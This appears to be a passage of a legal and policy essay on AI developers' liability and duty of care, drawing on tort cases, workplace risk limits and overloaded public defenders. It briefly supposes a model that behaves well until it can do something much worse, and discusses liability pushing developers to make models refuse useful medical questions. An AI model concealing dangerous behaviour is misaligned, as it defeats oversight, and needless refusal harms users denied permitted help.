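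How well this works depends on how often such warnings occur. If there were 1,000 for every catastrophe, a court could charge a thousandth of the catastrophe's cost each time. In Ramakrishnan's example, that would be $1 billion after the safer release and $5 billion after the more dangerous one, and the developer could pay either amount. With only ten warnings per catastrophe, it would owe $500 billion for one near miss after the more dangerous release. Weil concedes that punitive damages probably wouldn't deter the most extreme risks if warnings were that rare. He also recognises that a model might behave well until it had a chance to do something much worse, and so might give no warning.

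Existing law is another obstacle. American courts generally award punitive damages for malice or reckless indifference, which a careful developer may not have shown. The US Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional.

### Benefits the developer doesn't keep

Strict liability can also discourage a developer from doing things that help other people. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that answers questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Suppose its answers are worth $10 million a year to users and earn the developer $1 million, but a few people use them to harm themselves, causing $3 million in harm. The answers do much more good than harm, but a strictly liable developer would lose $2 million by giving them, so it would train the model to refuse. Under a negligence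 rule, it would owe nothing if a court agreed that answering was justified.

Lord Justice Bramwell gave the classic reply in *Powell v. Fall* (1880). Sparks from a traction engine had set fire to another hay-rick, although the engine's owner had not been negligent. Bramwell thought that if the engine could not earn enough to pay for the damage it did, the public was better off without it. Weil similarly expects developers to keep developing AI if it is as valuable as they claim. Both arguments assume that a developer's earnings roughly match the value of the good it does, but in the dosage example they are a tenth of that value.

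Weil proposes that governments cover the difference with subsidies. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would leave the problem unchanged, because a developer with a $20 million grant would still save $2 million by making its model refuse questions about medicine. The government would instead have to reward particular answers to particular questions, and he doubts that any agency could do that.

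The objection also weakens Honoré's argument, because it is less obviously fair to charge someone for all the losses on a bet when other people collect most of the winnings. But the injured person did not collect them either. If the public gains from the model, the public could pay her. Ramakrishnan sees a case for a government scheme to compensate people injured by AI, though he doubts that it should be limited to AI. Such a scheme would pay her what she is owed without making the developer pay all of it.

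### A duty or a price?

Strict liability can look like a charge for doing something permissible. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the waves drove it against the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court thought the crew had been right to stay but still made the shipowner pay $500 for the damage. The owner seems to have broken no duty and to have paid for using the dock.

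*Just Strict Liability*, a law review article, describes how judges and scholars have explained liability for dangerous activities in much the same way for nearly a century: the activity is reasonable, but its danger is so unusual that whoever carries it on should pay for the harm. The article warns that if strict liability is only a policy tool, officials can in effect subsidise any activity they favour by classing it as ordinarily dangerous and applying the more lenient negligence rule. A government that wanted its country to lead in AI would have an obvious motive to do this.

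Gardner instead treats a strict duty as a duty to succeed. A developer might put $10 billion in a bank account for future victims and then release its model to the public. If strict liability only sets a price for causing harm, the developer has done all that can be required of it. If strict liability imposes a duty, the developer will still wrong the people it injures, and a court might have reason to stop the release.

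New Jersey's bill uses the word "duty", and National Law Review reports that the state's attorney general could ask a court for an injunction. If courts treated an injury to a user as a violation of the bill, the state might be able to stop a provider from offering the chatbot. If they only ordered compensation, using the word "duty" would make little difference.

People can owe money for harm they couldn't prevent, so "ought implies can" is no objection to requiring compensation. But it does count against a duty never to injure anyone. Nobody who drives a car or runs a bakery can be sure of obeying that duty, and people can't give up every activity that might hurt somebody. A more plausible duty covers only unusually dangerous activities that people are free to avoid, such as releasing an unsafe model.

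A careful developer that injures someone may owe more than compensation, even if it breached no duty. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. We would think badly of him if he felt only what a bystander feels. He didn't act wrongly, but he has something to answer for, and paying compensation would not be enough. I find this easier to accept than the claim that he broke a duty. It suggests that the case for making a careful developer answer to the people it injures is stronger than the case for saying it breached its duty to them.

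### The invented example

On this view, the developer in the earlier example breaches its duty on the day it releases the model publicly. It had a duty to keep the risk at or below 0.1% a year, and its lack of better techniques doesn't make 0.5% acceptable. If the $10 billion loss occurs, the developer owes $10 billion.

A restricted release, at 0.05%, is within the tolerable level. But if the loss occurs, the developer owes the same $10 billion, however careful it was. People who think the duty changes can disagree about whether the developer owes that payment, because restricting access may have been all the changed duty required.

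If strict liability only requires the developer to pay for harm, the developer may still choose the public release. It will restrict access only if the lost profit is less than the $45 million a year that restriction saves in expected damages. For a developer with only $2 billion to lose, restriction would save $9 million a year. A duty to keep the risk below 0.1% rules out the public release for both developers, whatever they would earn from it.

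## Doctors, therapists and defence lawyers without adequate means

Doctors, therapists and defence lawyers often lack the skill, time or equipment their work calls for, and courts and professional bodies have had to decide what these professionals owe when that happens. In some cases they reduced the duty, in some they replaced it with a different one, and in others they left it unchanged.

### The junior doctor

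Martin Wilsher was born very prematurely in 1978 and needed extra oxygen. Too much oxygen can blind a premature baby, so the staff had to measure how much was in his blood. *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* recounts that a junior doctor put the monitor's catheter into a vein instead of an artery, which made the readings too low. Neither he nor the senior registrar noticed the mistake on the X-rays, and the registrar later put a replacement catheter into the same vein. The baby received too much oxygen and became nearly blind.

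The hospital's lawyers argued that the staff had done their best, given their experience. Most of the Court of Appeal judges refused to lower the standard of care for that reason. According to the UK Human Rights Blog (2017), they judged a hospital doctor by the skill appropriate to the post, such as that of a junior houseman in a specialised unit, regardless of how long he had held it. Mrs Weston, the learner driver, lost for much the same reason.

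But the court found that the registrar, not the junior doctor, had been negligent. Lord Justice Glidewell pointed out that an inexperienced doctor can often meet the standard by asking a senior colleague for help, and this one had asked the registrar to check his work.

Sir Nicolas Browne-Wilkinson, the third judge, thought it unfair to blame young doctors for lacking skills they had taken the job to learn. He suggested that a health authority may instead be directly liable to the patient if it doesn't provide doctors with enough skill and experience. PolyU's *Wilsher v Essex AHA 1988*, a university case note, connects this point with the need to supervise learners properly. Browne-Wilkinson left open what should happen if the authority proved that it couldn't afford more experienced doctors, but he said that courts should not avoid this awkward question by blaming doctors who were not really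 at fault.

His suggestion did not decide the case. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), the House of Lords ordered a new trial because several things other than oxygen could have caused the blindness, and it did not revisit the standard of care. In the United States, direct claims of this kind against hospitals are well established. *Reading Packet 11* (Pope, 2018) lists claims for choosing staff carelessly, keeping bad staff, and supervising staff badly, which includes having poor procedures or equipment.

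England's Court of Appeal confirmed the rule about posts in *FB v Princess Alexandra Hospital NHS Trust* (2017), where a fairly junior doctor had examined a 13-month-old girl in an emergency department. According to the New Law Journal, the judges treated taking a history and examining the patient as core skills, in which a doctor can't plead inexperience.

An engineer at an AI company is in something like the junior doctor's position. She may not know how to test for a dangerous ability, but she can tell someone senior that she doesn't. The company, like the hospital, has no one more senior to ask, and it decides how many safety staff to hire and how experienced they are.

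### The surgeon in Pascagoula

In May 1978, Terry Hall, aged 37, had an operation for a blocked bowel in Pascagoula, Mississippi. The operation went well. Her surgeon, Glyn Hilbun, stayed with her until mid-afternoon and then went home, where he was on call. He left no instructions about when the nurses should ring him, and he didn't ask about her again. During the night the nurses rang him about the patient in the next room, but nobody on the call mentioned Mrs Hall. At four in the morning her pulse was 140, and nobody sent for a doctor. She died about an hour later.

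Mr Hall sued his wife's surgeon, but the trial judge excluded his two expert witnesses because they came from Cleveland, Ohio, and didn't know how surgeons worked in Pascagoula. Under the old "locality rule", courts compared a doctor only with other doctors nearby. In *Hall v. Hilbun* (1985), the Supreme Court of Mississippi gave Mr Hall a new trial and replaced the rule with one that treats a doctor's competence and equipment differently.

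Doctors must meet the same standard of competence wherever they practise, but what they are required to do depends on the equipment reasonably available to them. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, calls this a "resource-based national standard of care". A surgeon in Pascagoula or Cleveland has to know that a pulse of 140 is a danger signal, but a doctor in rural Noxubee County is not at fault for failing to do a CAT scan if no scanner is reasonably available.

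The court still required doctors to have a realistic understanding of the limits of their competence and to know what specialised services larger cities offer. A doctor's duty to send a patient elsewhere depends on whether there is time, whether the journey would endanger the patient, and whether the other hospital is enough better to justify the trouble and expense. The judges left the details to later cases. On this approach, a doctor who is blameless for not scanning a patient may still be negligent for not sending her to Jackson.

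Hilbun complained about the quality of the nursing. The court replied that this "only increases his own responsibility". He had worked at the hospital for about sixteen years and knew what the nurses could and couldn't do, so he should have given them more precise instructions. One of the experts from Cleveland had explained that a surgeon who doubts the nurses can write on the chart that they must call him if the pulse rises above 110, the temperature goes over 101°F or the blood pressure drops below 100.

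This applies to AI developers almost without change. A developer owes just as much when it knows that its filters miss many attacks, and that knowledge is a reason to watch the system more closely and to decide in advance what will make it intervene.

The allowance made for doctors who lack equipment is harder to extend to AI developers. People in Noxubee County fall ill whether or not the county has a scanner, and they would be worse off if the local doctor refused to see anyone until it got one. If a small AI company can't afford to test a powerful model, it can withhold the model without making anyone ill.

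### Two prisoners

In *Knight v Home Office* (1990), a mentally ill prisoner hanged himself in a prison hospital wing. The staff knew he might try to kill himself and were checking on him at least every fifteen minutes. A psychiatric hospital would have had more nurses per patient and could have watched him more closely. Mr Justice Pill held that a prison's hospital wing did not have to match a psychiatric hospital, because the two had different functions, and that the staff had not been negligent.

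Pill did set a minimum. He said that if a large prison had no medical facilities at all, the government could not use lack of money as a defence. But a prison could lack a great deal and still meet that minimum. In a written answer to Parliament recorded in Hansard (1991), the government accepted that local prisons ought to have the option of a ward where staff could watch acutely suicidal prisoners around the clock, but said this was not yet feasible at several prisons and would follow as resources became available.

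Nine years after *Knight*, another High Court judge reached a different view in *Margaret Brooks v Home Office*, a case about a pregnant woman on remand. The issues were whether it was negligent not to transfer her to an outside hospital and whether this caused the stillbirth of one of her twins (Gledhill, 1999). Mr Justice Garland held that she was entitled to the same standard of obstetric care as a woman at liberty, allowing for the practical constraints of custody. The prison doctor had waited too long to get specialist help, but Brooks lost because the judge was not satisfied that acceptable care would have saved the twin.

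The two decisions conflict less than they appear to. In *Knight*, the prison was looking after the man itself with the staff it had, and the lack of means reduced its duty. In *Brooks*, the lack of means turned the duty into one to refer, because an ordinary maternity hospital already had everything the woman needed. The prison doctor only had to realise that her care was beyond his competence and send her there.

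Another possibility is that judges had come to expect more for prisoners. The rules did change later. According to the High Court's *Razumas v Ministry of Justice* (2018), prison governors had to work with local health services from 2010 to give prisoners the same quality and range of care as the public. The United Nations' Nelson Mandela Rules, quoted in *Psychiatric and legal considerations for ketamine treatment within prison settings*, set the same standard. A court might therefore decide *Knight* differently today.

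Even so, a duty to give patients the same care as everyone else does not require unlimited care. In *K, R (on the application of) v West London Mental Health NHS Trust*, the High Court said that patients have "no absolute right to treatment" under the health service's statutory duties, because its budgets are limited.

*Razumas* also shows that liability can depend on which institution has to provide the means. Mr Razumas received negligent medical care in several prisons and lost a leg. He sued the Ministry of Justice, which was responsible for the prisons. By then, Parliament had made the National Health Service responsible for prisoners' health care. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Ministry of Justice not liable for clinical negligence in prison* (2018) reports that the judge found the people who treated him had been acting for the local health trust, and the ministry was not liable. An AI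 developer that hires an outside firm to test its models has no such statute to rely on, and it still decides whether to release them.

### When every hospital is full

A doctor can't refer a patient to a better hospital if every hospital in the region is full. In 2009 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, published guidance on "crisis standards of care" for such emergencies. Under these standards, hospitals may put beds in corridors, ask nurses to care for more patients than usual, and give a scarce ventilator to the patient who is more likely to survive. Idaho activated crisis standards statewide in September 2021, when Covid-19 patients filled its hospitals.

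In a shortage, the duty to each patient does shrink. A patient who would have got a ventilator in an ordinary year may not get one, and the doctor who gives it to someone else wrongs nobody. Some legislatures went further and protected hospitals from lawsuits. New York's law of April 2020 protected them from suits over most harm done in treating patients during the emergency, and it expressly excluded the results of staff or equipment shortages from gross negligence. Legislators narrowed the law within months and repealed it in 2021, after many deaths in nursing homes.

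Several features make the lower standard tolerable. The disease came from outside the hospital. The state decides when the emergency begins and ends, so a hospital can't declare one to suit itself. The Institute of Medicine also stressed that hospitals have a duty to plan for shortages they can foresee. If a hospital had sold half its ventilators the previous winter to save money, the shortage would be partly its own doing, and relatives could fairly blame it for the sale even if its doctors shared out the remaining machines perfectly.

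A developer that says it lacks time because a competitor is about to release something is in a different position. No public authority has declared an emergency, and the developer is helping to set the pace. The comparison would be better if criminals were already using a stolen model to attack hospitals and a developer rushed out an imperfect tool to defend them. People might then accept a tool tested for only a week.

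### Why psychiatrists had to act on predictions they couldn't trust

In the summer of 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he would kill a young woman when she returned from Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They held him briefly, found him rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. The head of psychiatry then ordered that nobody take further steps to confine him. Poddar stopped coming to therapy. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and in October he killed her.

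Tatiana Tarasoff's parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) the therapists and the American Psychiatric Association made an argument that AI developers could borrow. They said that therapists can't reliably predict violence and are wrong more often than right, so a duty to act on such predictions would require more than they can do.

The California Supreme Court accepted that violence is difficult to predict but still imposed a duty on therapists. A therapist who decides, or by the standards of the profession should decide, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

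In answer to the argument about prediction, the judges said that therapists need only use the skill that therapists ordinarily have, and that proof that a therapist guessed wrong would not be enough to show negligence. They observed that the therapists in this case had predicted the violence, and that the complaint was about what they did next. They also thought it reasonable to accept some unnecessary warnings, because an unnecessary warning may embarrass a patient and damage his therapy, while a missing one may lead to somebody's death.

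Justice Mosk agreed only in part. He would have limited the duty to therapists who had actually predicted violence, because he doubted the profession had any standards for predicting it. California's legislature later moved in his direction. Under a statute first passed in 1985, a psychotherapist can be liable for failing to protect someone only if the patient has told the therapist of a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist who tells the victim and the police is protected from liability.

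Research since then suggests that the psychiatrists were right to be modest about their ability to predict violence. Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner (1993) followed patients whom clinicians in a psychiatric emergency department had judged likely to be violent, and compared them with similar patients who had caused no such concern. Over the next six months, 53% of the first group were violent, compared with 36% of the second, so the clinicians' judgments had some predictive value, but not much.

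Structured questionnaires have helped somewhat. Fazel, Singh, Doll and Grann (2012) combined studies of risk assessment tools covering nearly 25,000 people. Of the people the violence tools rated as moderate or high risk, 41% went on to be violent, and of those rated as low risk, 91% did not. A newer tool, OxMIV, which Fazel and colleagues built from Swedish records of people with severe mental illness, is also much better at identifying safe people than dangerous ones. When the researchers set it to flag anyone with at least a 5% risk of committing a violent crime within a year, only about one in nine of the people it flagged committed one in that time.

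These figures depend heavily on how common violence is in the group. About a third of the people studied in the 2012 review became violent. The tools identified 92% of them, but also flagged 64% of the people who didn't become violent. Suppose a therapist used the same tools on 1,000 outpatients, of whom only 20 would ever seriously hurt anyone. The tools would flag 18 of the 20, along with about 627 harmless people, so fewer than 3% of the people flagged would be dangerous. It would be absurd to warn somebody about everyone flagged. A patient who says whom he plans to kill, and when, provides much better evidence than any questionnaire. This may be the best argument for the narrower duty in California's statute.

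The duty may also have done harm. Griffin Edwards (2014) compared American states before and after they adopted such duties and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5%. He suggested this could be because patients stop confiding in their therapists or because therapists avoid dangerous patients. The estimate rests on a fairly small number of legal changes, and other things were affecting homicide rates at the time.

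A company that runs a chatbot can be in a position like a therapist's. Users sometimes describe plans to hurt people, the company can read what they write, and its software for spotting such messages makes mistakes. The number of users makes false alarms a far worse problem. Suppose a company has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning a murder. A filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only one in a thousand of the others would produce 90 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones. The company could not sensibly call the police about each alarm. It could have the chatbot refuse to help, and have trained staff read the most alarming conversations and report those that name a victim.

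The comparison with therapists fails when the danger comes from the model itself. Poddar was a danger to Tatiana Tarasoff before he met a therapist, and the hospital would not have made her safer by refusing to treat him. His therapists had to choose how to respond to a danger they hadn't created, whereas a developer can prevent the danger from an untested model by not releasing it.

### Lawyers with too many clients

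In the United States, a person who faces prison and can't afford a lawyer has a constitutional right to one at public expense. These lawyers often have far more clients than they can properly represent. They can't interview witnesses or look for evidence before advising a client to plead guilty, and sometimes they can't even meet the client first.

The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 06-441* (2006) says that the duties of competence and diligence apply in full to lawyers for the poor, even when their caseloads are heavy. A lawyer who has too many clients must not take new ones. If a court keeps appointing her, she should ask it to stop. If she works for a public defender's office, she should ask her supervisor to reassign some of her cases, and if the supervisor does nothing, she should go to the head of the office and then to whoever governs it. If that fails too, she should ask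 the court for permission to withdraw from enough cases to represent the remaining clients properly. If the court refuses, she must obey and do what she can. Supervisors who know about the overload and could reduce it also have responsibilities.

An overloaded defence lawyer still has the same duty to existing clients, and keeps it by declining new ones. A lawyer who accepts a hundred-and-first client serves that person badly and also has less time for the other hundred.

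Researchers can estimate how many clients are too many for one lawyer. The *National Public Defense Workload Study* (2023), by Pace, Brink, Lee and Hanlon, asked 33 experienced criminal defence lawyers how much time a reasonably effective defence takes. The lawyers gave separate answers for eleven types of case and revised them over several rounds until they agreed. The table shows some of their answers. The last column assumes a lawyer who works 2,080 hours a year, or 40 hours every week, on that type of case alone.

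| Type of case | Hours per case | Cases per year |
|---|---|---|
| Felony that could bring life without parole | 286 | 7 |
| Murder | 248 | 8 |
| Mid-level felony | 57 | 36 |
| Low-level felony | 35 | 59 |
| More serious misdemeanour | 22.3 | 93 |
| Less serious misdemeanour | 13.8 | 150 |

The older limits, from 1973, were 150 felonies or 400 misdemeanours a year, which leaves about 14 hours for a felony and 5 for a misdemeanour. The newer figures are the considered opinions of defence lawyers, who have an interest in smaller caseloads. The researchers didn't measure whether clients do better when their lawyers spend that long. But even if the lawyers' estimates are double what a case needs, 14 hours would still be too few for most felonies, including murders.

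If lawyers decline cases, some defendants will have no lawyer, and courts in Massachusetts and Oregon have had to decide what happens to them. In Massachusetts, the private lawyers who represent most poor defendants began refusing new cases in May 2025 because of low pay. That July, Justice Dalila Wendlandt of the state's Supreme Judicial Court ordered courts in the two counties around Boston to apply a procedure her court had first set out in 2004. The procedure required them to release defendants who had spent more than seven days in jail without a lawyer and to dismiss charges against people who had gone 45 days without one. Within weeks, a judge in Boston had dismissed more than a hundred cases. The legislature then raised the lawyers' pay and funded more public defenders.

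Oregon has had a shortage of defence lawyers for years. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld an order to release defendants held in jail for seven days without a lawyer, except those charged with murder. In February 2026 the Oregon Supreme Court ruled that judges must dismiss a misdemeanour case if the defendant has had no lawyer for 60 days after first appearing in court, and a felony case after 90 days. Prosecutors can usually bring the charges again once a lawyer is available.

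Under these rulings, some of the people released may be dangerous, and some victims will wait longer for a trial. The exception for murder charges shows that judges took these harms seriously, but they still didn't allow the state to prosecute people while providing only whatever defence it could manage.

An AI developer has more in common with the state than with a defence lawyer, although the developer and the lawyer both have too few means to do their work safely. The state puts the defendant in danger by starting the prosecution, and it may do so only if it provides a defence lawyer as a safeguard. If it can't, it has to stop. The conditional duty not to release a model without making it safe has the same structure. In Massachusetts, the state was also able to find more money for lawyers once it could no longer prosecute people without them.

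### Existing dangers and new ones

The next table sorts the cases by what happened to the duty.

| Who lacked what | What happened to the duty |
|---|---|
| Junior doctor in *Wilsher*, experience | Stood, but he could meet it by asking for help |
| Rural doctor under *Hall*, equipment | Shrank, with a duty to refer where practical |
| Surgeon in *Hall*, reliable nurses | Stood, and required more precise instructions |
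| Prison in *Knight*, staff for closer supervision | Shrank, but not below a minimum |
| Prison doctor in *Brooks*, specialist skill | Changed into a duty to refer promptly |
| Hospitals in a pandemic, beds and ventilators | Shrank until the emergency ended |
| Therapists in *Tarasoff*, reliable predictions | Changed into a duty to protect the likely victim |
| Overloaded defence lawyer, time | Stood for existing clients, with a duty to decline new ones |
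| State, lawyers for defendants | Stood, so the state had to release people or drop charges |

The duty shrank only where the danger already existed, the professional could not reasonably withdraw, and nobody else could supply what was missing in time. A full hospital in a pandemic meets all three conditions. The rural doctor meets them when there is no time to move the patient. The prison in *Knight* least clearly meets the third condition, because the government could have paid for more nurses, which is one reason the decision is hard to defend today.

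If someone else had the means, the professional's duty became a duty to get help from them. Her original duty remained if she could decline the work without leaving anyone in greater danger, and she then had to decline. The cases don't fit this pattern perfectly, since an overloaded lawyer who declines a client leaves him without a lawyer for a while. The rule is acceptable largely because the state can then find him one or drop the charges.

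Whether the danger would exist anyway matters most, because it determines what to compare the result with. Suppose a patient has a 40% chance of dying without an operation, and the operation has a 5% chance of killing her but otherwise cures her. The surgeon lowers her risk of death by 35 percentage points, even though 5% is a high risk by ordinary standards. In the earlier invented example, the developer's safety techniques reduce the yearly risk from 2% to 0.5%, but nobody faces the 2% unless the developer releases the model. Compared with not releasing it, a public release adds 0.5 percentage points of yearly risk.

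Developers can object that some models also reduce existing dangers, as one that speeds up cancer research would. The developer of such a model is more like a doctor than the developer of a model for writing advertisements is. However, a patient who faces the risk of an operation also expects to benefit from it and has usually agreed to it, whereas the cancer research model would put strangers at risk. A doctor whose treatment of one patient gave the neighbours a small chance of losing their savings could not justify it by saying that medicine has no safer method.

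A developer may also say that the danger would exist anyway because a rival will release a similar model. If that is true, the developer's position is somewhat more like the doctor's, but how much more depends on whether its own release adds to the danger.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, the danger exists, and the developer owes the people at risk at least the protection that the therapists owed Tatiana Tarasoff. But the therapists had not made Poddar dangerous, so the developer would be more like a doctor who has infected his own patient. He must treat her as well as he can, but the lack of a good treatment doesn't excuse his having infected her.

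## Engineers and manufacturers without a safe design

Unlike Tatiana Tarasoff's therapists, car makers, drug companies and mine owners create the dangers they have to deal with. If they can't make a risk small, they can usually stop the activity that causes it, as an AI developer can. Judges and regulators have had to decide when they must stop.

### What "reasonably practicable" means

Edwards, a timberman, died when an unsupported wall beside a coal mine roadway fell on him. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. According to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case note from the legal advice charity CASCAIDr, this duty was absolute, and an owner who broke it could escape liability only by proving that avoiding the breach was not "reasonably practicable".

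In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), England's Court of Appeal held that the Board had not proved its defence that shoring up the roadway was not reasonably practicable. The Board had to shore up only the roadways that needed it, and it had not weighed the cost and trouble of doing so against the danger.

Lord Justice Asquith gave what Old Square Chambers, a group of barristers, calls the classic explanation of "reasonably practicable". He said the phrase is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may omit the precaution only if there is "a gross disproportion between them" and the risk is insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The owner must do this before an accident, so a company can't leave out a precaution without thinking and then justify itself by working out how expensive it would have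 been.

Asquith's test is stricter than Learned Hand's formula. In the earlier invented example, Hand's formula doesn't require the developer to spend $60 million a year restricting access to prevent an expected loss of $45 million. Asquith's test probably does, because the cost is only a third more than the loss. If restriction cost $2 billion a year, the developer would have a good defence. Asquith gave no ratio at which the disproportion becomes gross, so cases in between are uncertain.

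The test works best for precautions that exist. A measure that nobody knows how to take is not reasonably practicable, so the test might allow an owner to keep operating a mine that nothing could make safe, unless judges counted closing it as a precaution.

### The Health and Safety Executive's upper limit

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, deals with this problem by setting a limit on the risk itself. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) describes three tests that regulators use. The first sets a maximum risk that nobody should have to bear. The second compares the costs and benefits of each precaution, as Hand did. The third requires only that a company use state-of-the-art controls, which is close to the view that a developer owes only what it can do.

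HSE doesn't accept the last test on its own because that test often ignores costs and benefits. For example, it could require furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as medicine factories. HSE combines the three tests and gives priority to the fixed maximum when risks are very high. It regards any risk above that maximum as unacceptable, whatever the activity's benefits, and would rule the activity out unless someone can change it to lower the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. An owner can't keep the activity going by showing that a safer method would cost too much.

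| Risk | HSE's figure, per year |
|---|---|
| Upper limit for the death of an individual worker | 1 in 1,000 |
| Upper limit for the death of a member of the public who bears the risk "in the wider interest of society" | 1 in 10,000 |
| Upper limit for an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site | 1 in 5,000 |
| Level below which HSE usually considers an individual's risk of death insignificant | 1 in 1,000,000 |

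The two upper limits for individuals come from HSE's work on nuclear power, which HSE first published in February 1988. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, still bases its decisions on the same approach.

HSE also considers a ban when a risk is very high and nobody can find reasonable controls "that one could feel confident would work in practice". This would cover a developer that has a safety technique but can't tell whether it worked. When evidence is missing, HSE reasons from plausible bad outcomes, up to the worst possible one if the uncertainty is great enough. For example, it may regulate a chemical that might cause cancer as if it did.

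Such bans are rare. One, from 1967, covers 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that is very hard to contain because it turns directly from a solid into a vapour. Another covers pottery glazes made with raw lead, which had poisoned many workers. Potters could obey it because manufacturers had already developed glazes that contained less lead or released less of it into the body, and the law then required everyone to use them.

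HSE admits that its upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, about a twentieth of the limit. HSE derived the limits from the activities that are hardest to control and calls them guidelines rather than rigid rules. It also allows exceptions, such as for emergency workers who briefly take very high risks to save lives.

Some of HSE's other limits depend directly on what industry can achieve. For certain dangerous substances with no known safe dose, it set the maximum exposure at the level that was reasonably practicable in the kind of work where exposure was hardest to control. In those workplaces, the lack of better techniques did make the rule more lenient.

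HSE is stricter about dangers that don't exist yet. It advises against most new housing near chemical plants if a typical resident's yearly risk of death would exceed 10 in a million, a tenth of its upper limit for the public. One reason is that refusing permission for new houses costs little compared with making existing ones safer. An unreleased AI model is more like a house that hasn't been built than one that has.

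HSE's figures count deaths, so they don't apply directly to a $10 billion loss. Suppose instead that the invented model's accident would kill 50 people. The public release's risk of 0.5% a year would be 25 times HSE's limit for an accident of that size, and the restricted release's 0.05% would still be two and a half times the limit. But if the victims could be anyone in a country of 68 million people, each person's yearly risk from the public release would be about 1 in 270 million, which HSE would consider insignificant. A regulator that looked only at the risk to each individual would therefore allow both releases. HSE designed its large-accident limit for industrial sites and says it may not suit very different risks, but AI needs some limit of that kind.

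### The rabies vaccine

American product liability law makes an exception for some dangerous products that nobody can make safe. The exception comes from comment k, a note in the previous edition of the *Restatement of Torts* (1965). The Climate Change and Public Health Law Site's *Comment k* (2002) reproduces the whole text.

The main example is Pasteur's rabies vaccine, which quite often had very serious effects. But the disease always led to a dreadful death, so selling and using the vaccine was "fully justified". If the seller prepares such a product properly and gives proper directions and warnings, the product is not defective, and the seller is not strictly liable for the injuries it causes. The comment extends this rule to new drugs whose safety nobody can yet guarantee, as long as the experience so far justifies selling them.

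An AI developer could argue that its model, too, is "quite incapable of being made safe" with present knowledge, but comment k would also require it to show that the model does enough good to justify the danger, as the vaccine did. Even then, comment k would protect the developer only from strict liability, and it could still be liable for negligence.

In *White v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc.* (1988), the Ohio Supreme Court majority held that courts must decide case by case whether a drug, or even a vaccine, is unavoidably unsafe. The majority found that a whooping cough vaccine was. Justice Douglas agreed with the rule but disagreed with that finding.

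Comment k is unpopular. Writers have called it "an enigma" and "a monumental failure", and Henderson and Twerski argue in *Drug Design Liability* (2023) that courts should let it fall out of use. Critics object mostly to how it is written. The idea that a product's benefits can justify a danger nobody can remove would survive without it.

### A pool with a slippery bottom

In May 1974, Gary O'Brien, aged 23, arrived uninvited at a house in New Jersey and dived into an above-ground swimming pool, either from a platform or the roof of an eight-foot-high garage. The water was about three and a half feet deep. His hands slid apart on the vinyl bottom and his head struck it. A notice on the outside of the pool read "DO NOT DIVE" in half-inch letters.

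O'Brien's expert testified that wet vinyl was more than twice as slippery as the rubber latex in sunken pools, but admitted he knew of no above-ground pool lined with anything except vinyl. The manufacturer's expert said the slipperiness was a safety feature, because it let a diver's arms glide forward and protect his head. The trial judge let the jury consider only the warning, not whether the design was defective. The jury decided that O'Brien was 85% to blame, which barred him from compensation.

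In *O'Brien v. Muskin Corp* (1983), a majority of the Supreme Court of New Jersey ordered a new trial and said that O'Brien did not have to prove that a safer design existed. A jury could find that the pool's risks outweighed its usefulness even if there was no other way to line the bottom. A product might be "state-of-the-art" and still fail this comparison.

The majority would more readily accept a danger in an essential product that can be designed in only one way than the same danger in a luxury. They said some products are so dangerous and of so little use that the manufacturer should pay for the injuries they cause. They added that this cost might persuade the manufacturer not to sell such a product, even if it had made the product as safe as possible.

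Justice Schreiber disagreed and would have found no design defect in a product with an adequate warning and no known alternative. The majority replied that under his rule, manufacturers could protect themselves from liability with a warning label, no matter how many people their products killed or maimed.

In *O'Brien*, the court held only that a jury should decide whether the pool was defective. New Jersey's 1987 statute, described earlier, then gave manufacturers more protection. Many other American courts normally require the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. A developer could benefit from that requirement if nobody knows how to build a safer model.

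### A drug that nobody should take

Drug makers face a more demanding rule in Pennsylvania. Catherine Lance took Redux, an appetite suppressant made by Wyeth, for several months in 1997. The label carried a prominent warning that the drug increased the risk of pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs). Wyeth withdrew Redux that September after reports of heart disease. In 2004 doctors diagnosed Lance with pulmonary hypertension, and she died within a month.

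Her mother, Patsy Lance, claimed that Redux was too dangerous for anyone to take and that Wyeth had been negligent to sell it. She did not complain about the warning. Wyeth answered that a drug company could be liable only for impurities or inadequate warnings. It pointed out that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved Redux and, as late as August 1997, had refused a petition to withdraw it.

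In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania rejected Wyeth's rule and held that a company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too dangerous for anyone. Wyeth couldn't rely on comment k, which covers only products that do some group of people more good than harm. A company could offer FDA approval as evidence of care, but that evidence wasn't conclusive.

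Bexis (2014), who criticises the decision on a blog about drug litigation, quotes the judges' description of the duty as a "continuum". At one end, the company must warn people of a danger, and warn them more strongly if that isn't enough. At the other end, it must not start selling the drug, or must stop selling it. This is close to the view that a developer's duty changes into other duties, and it allows a court to treat the sale itself as careless. Lord Reid suggested the same about playing cricket on a dangerous ground, but only in passing.

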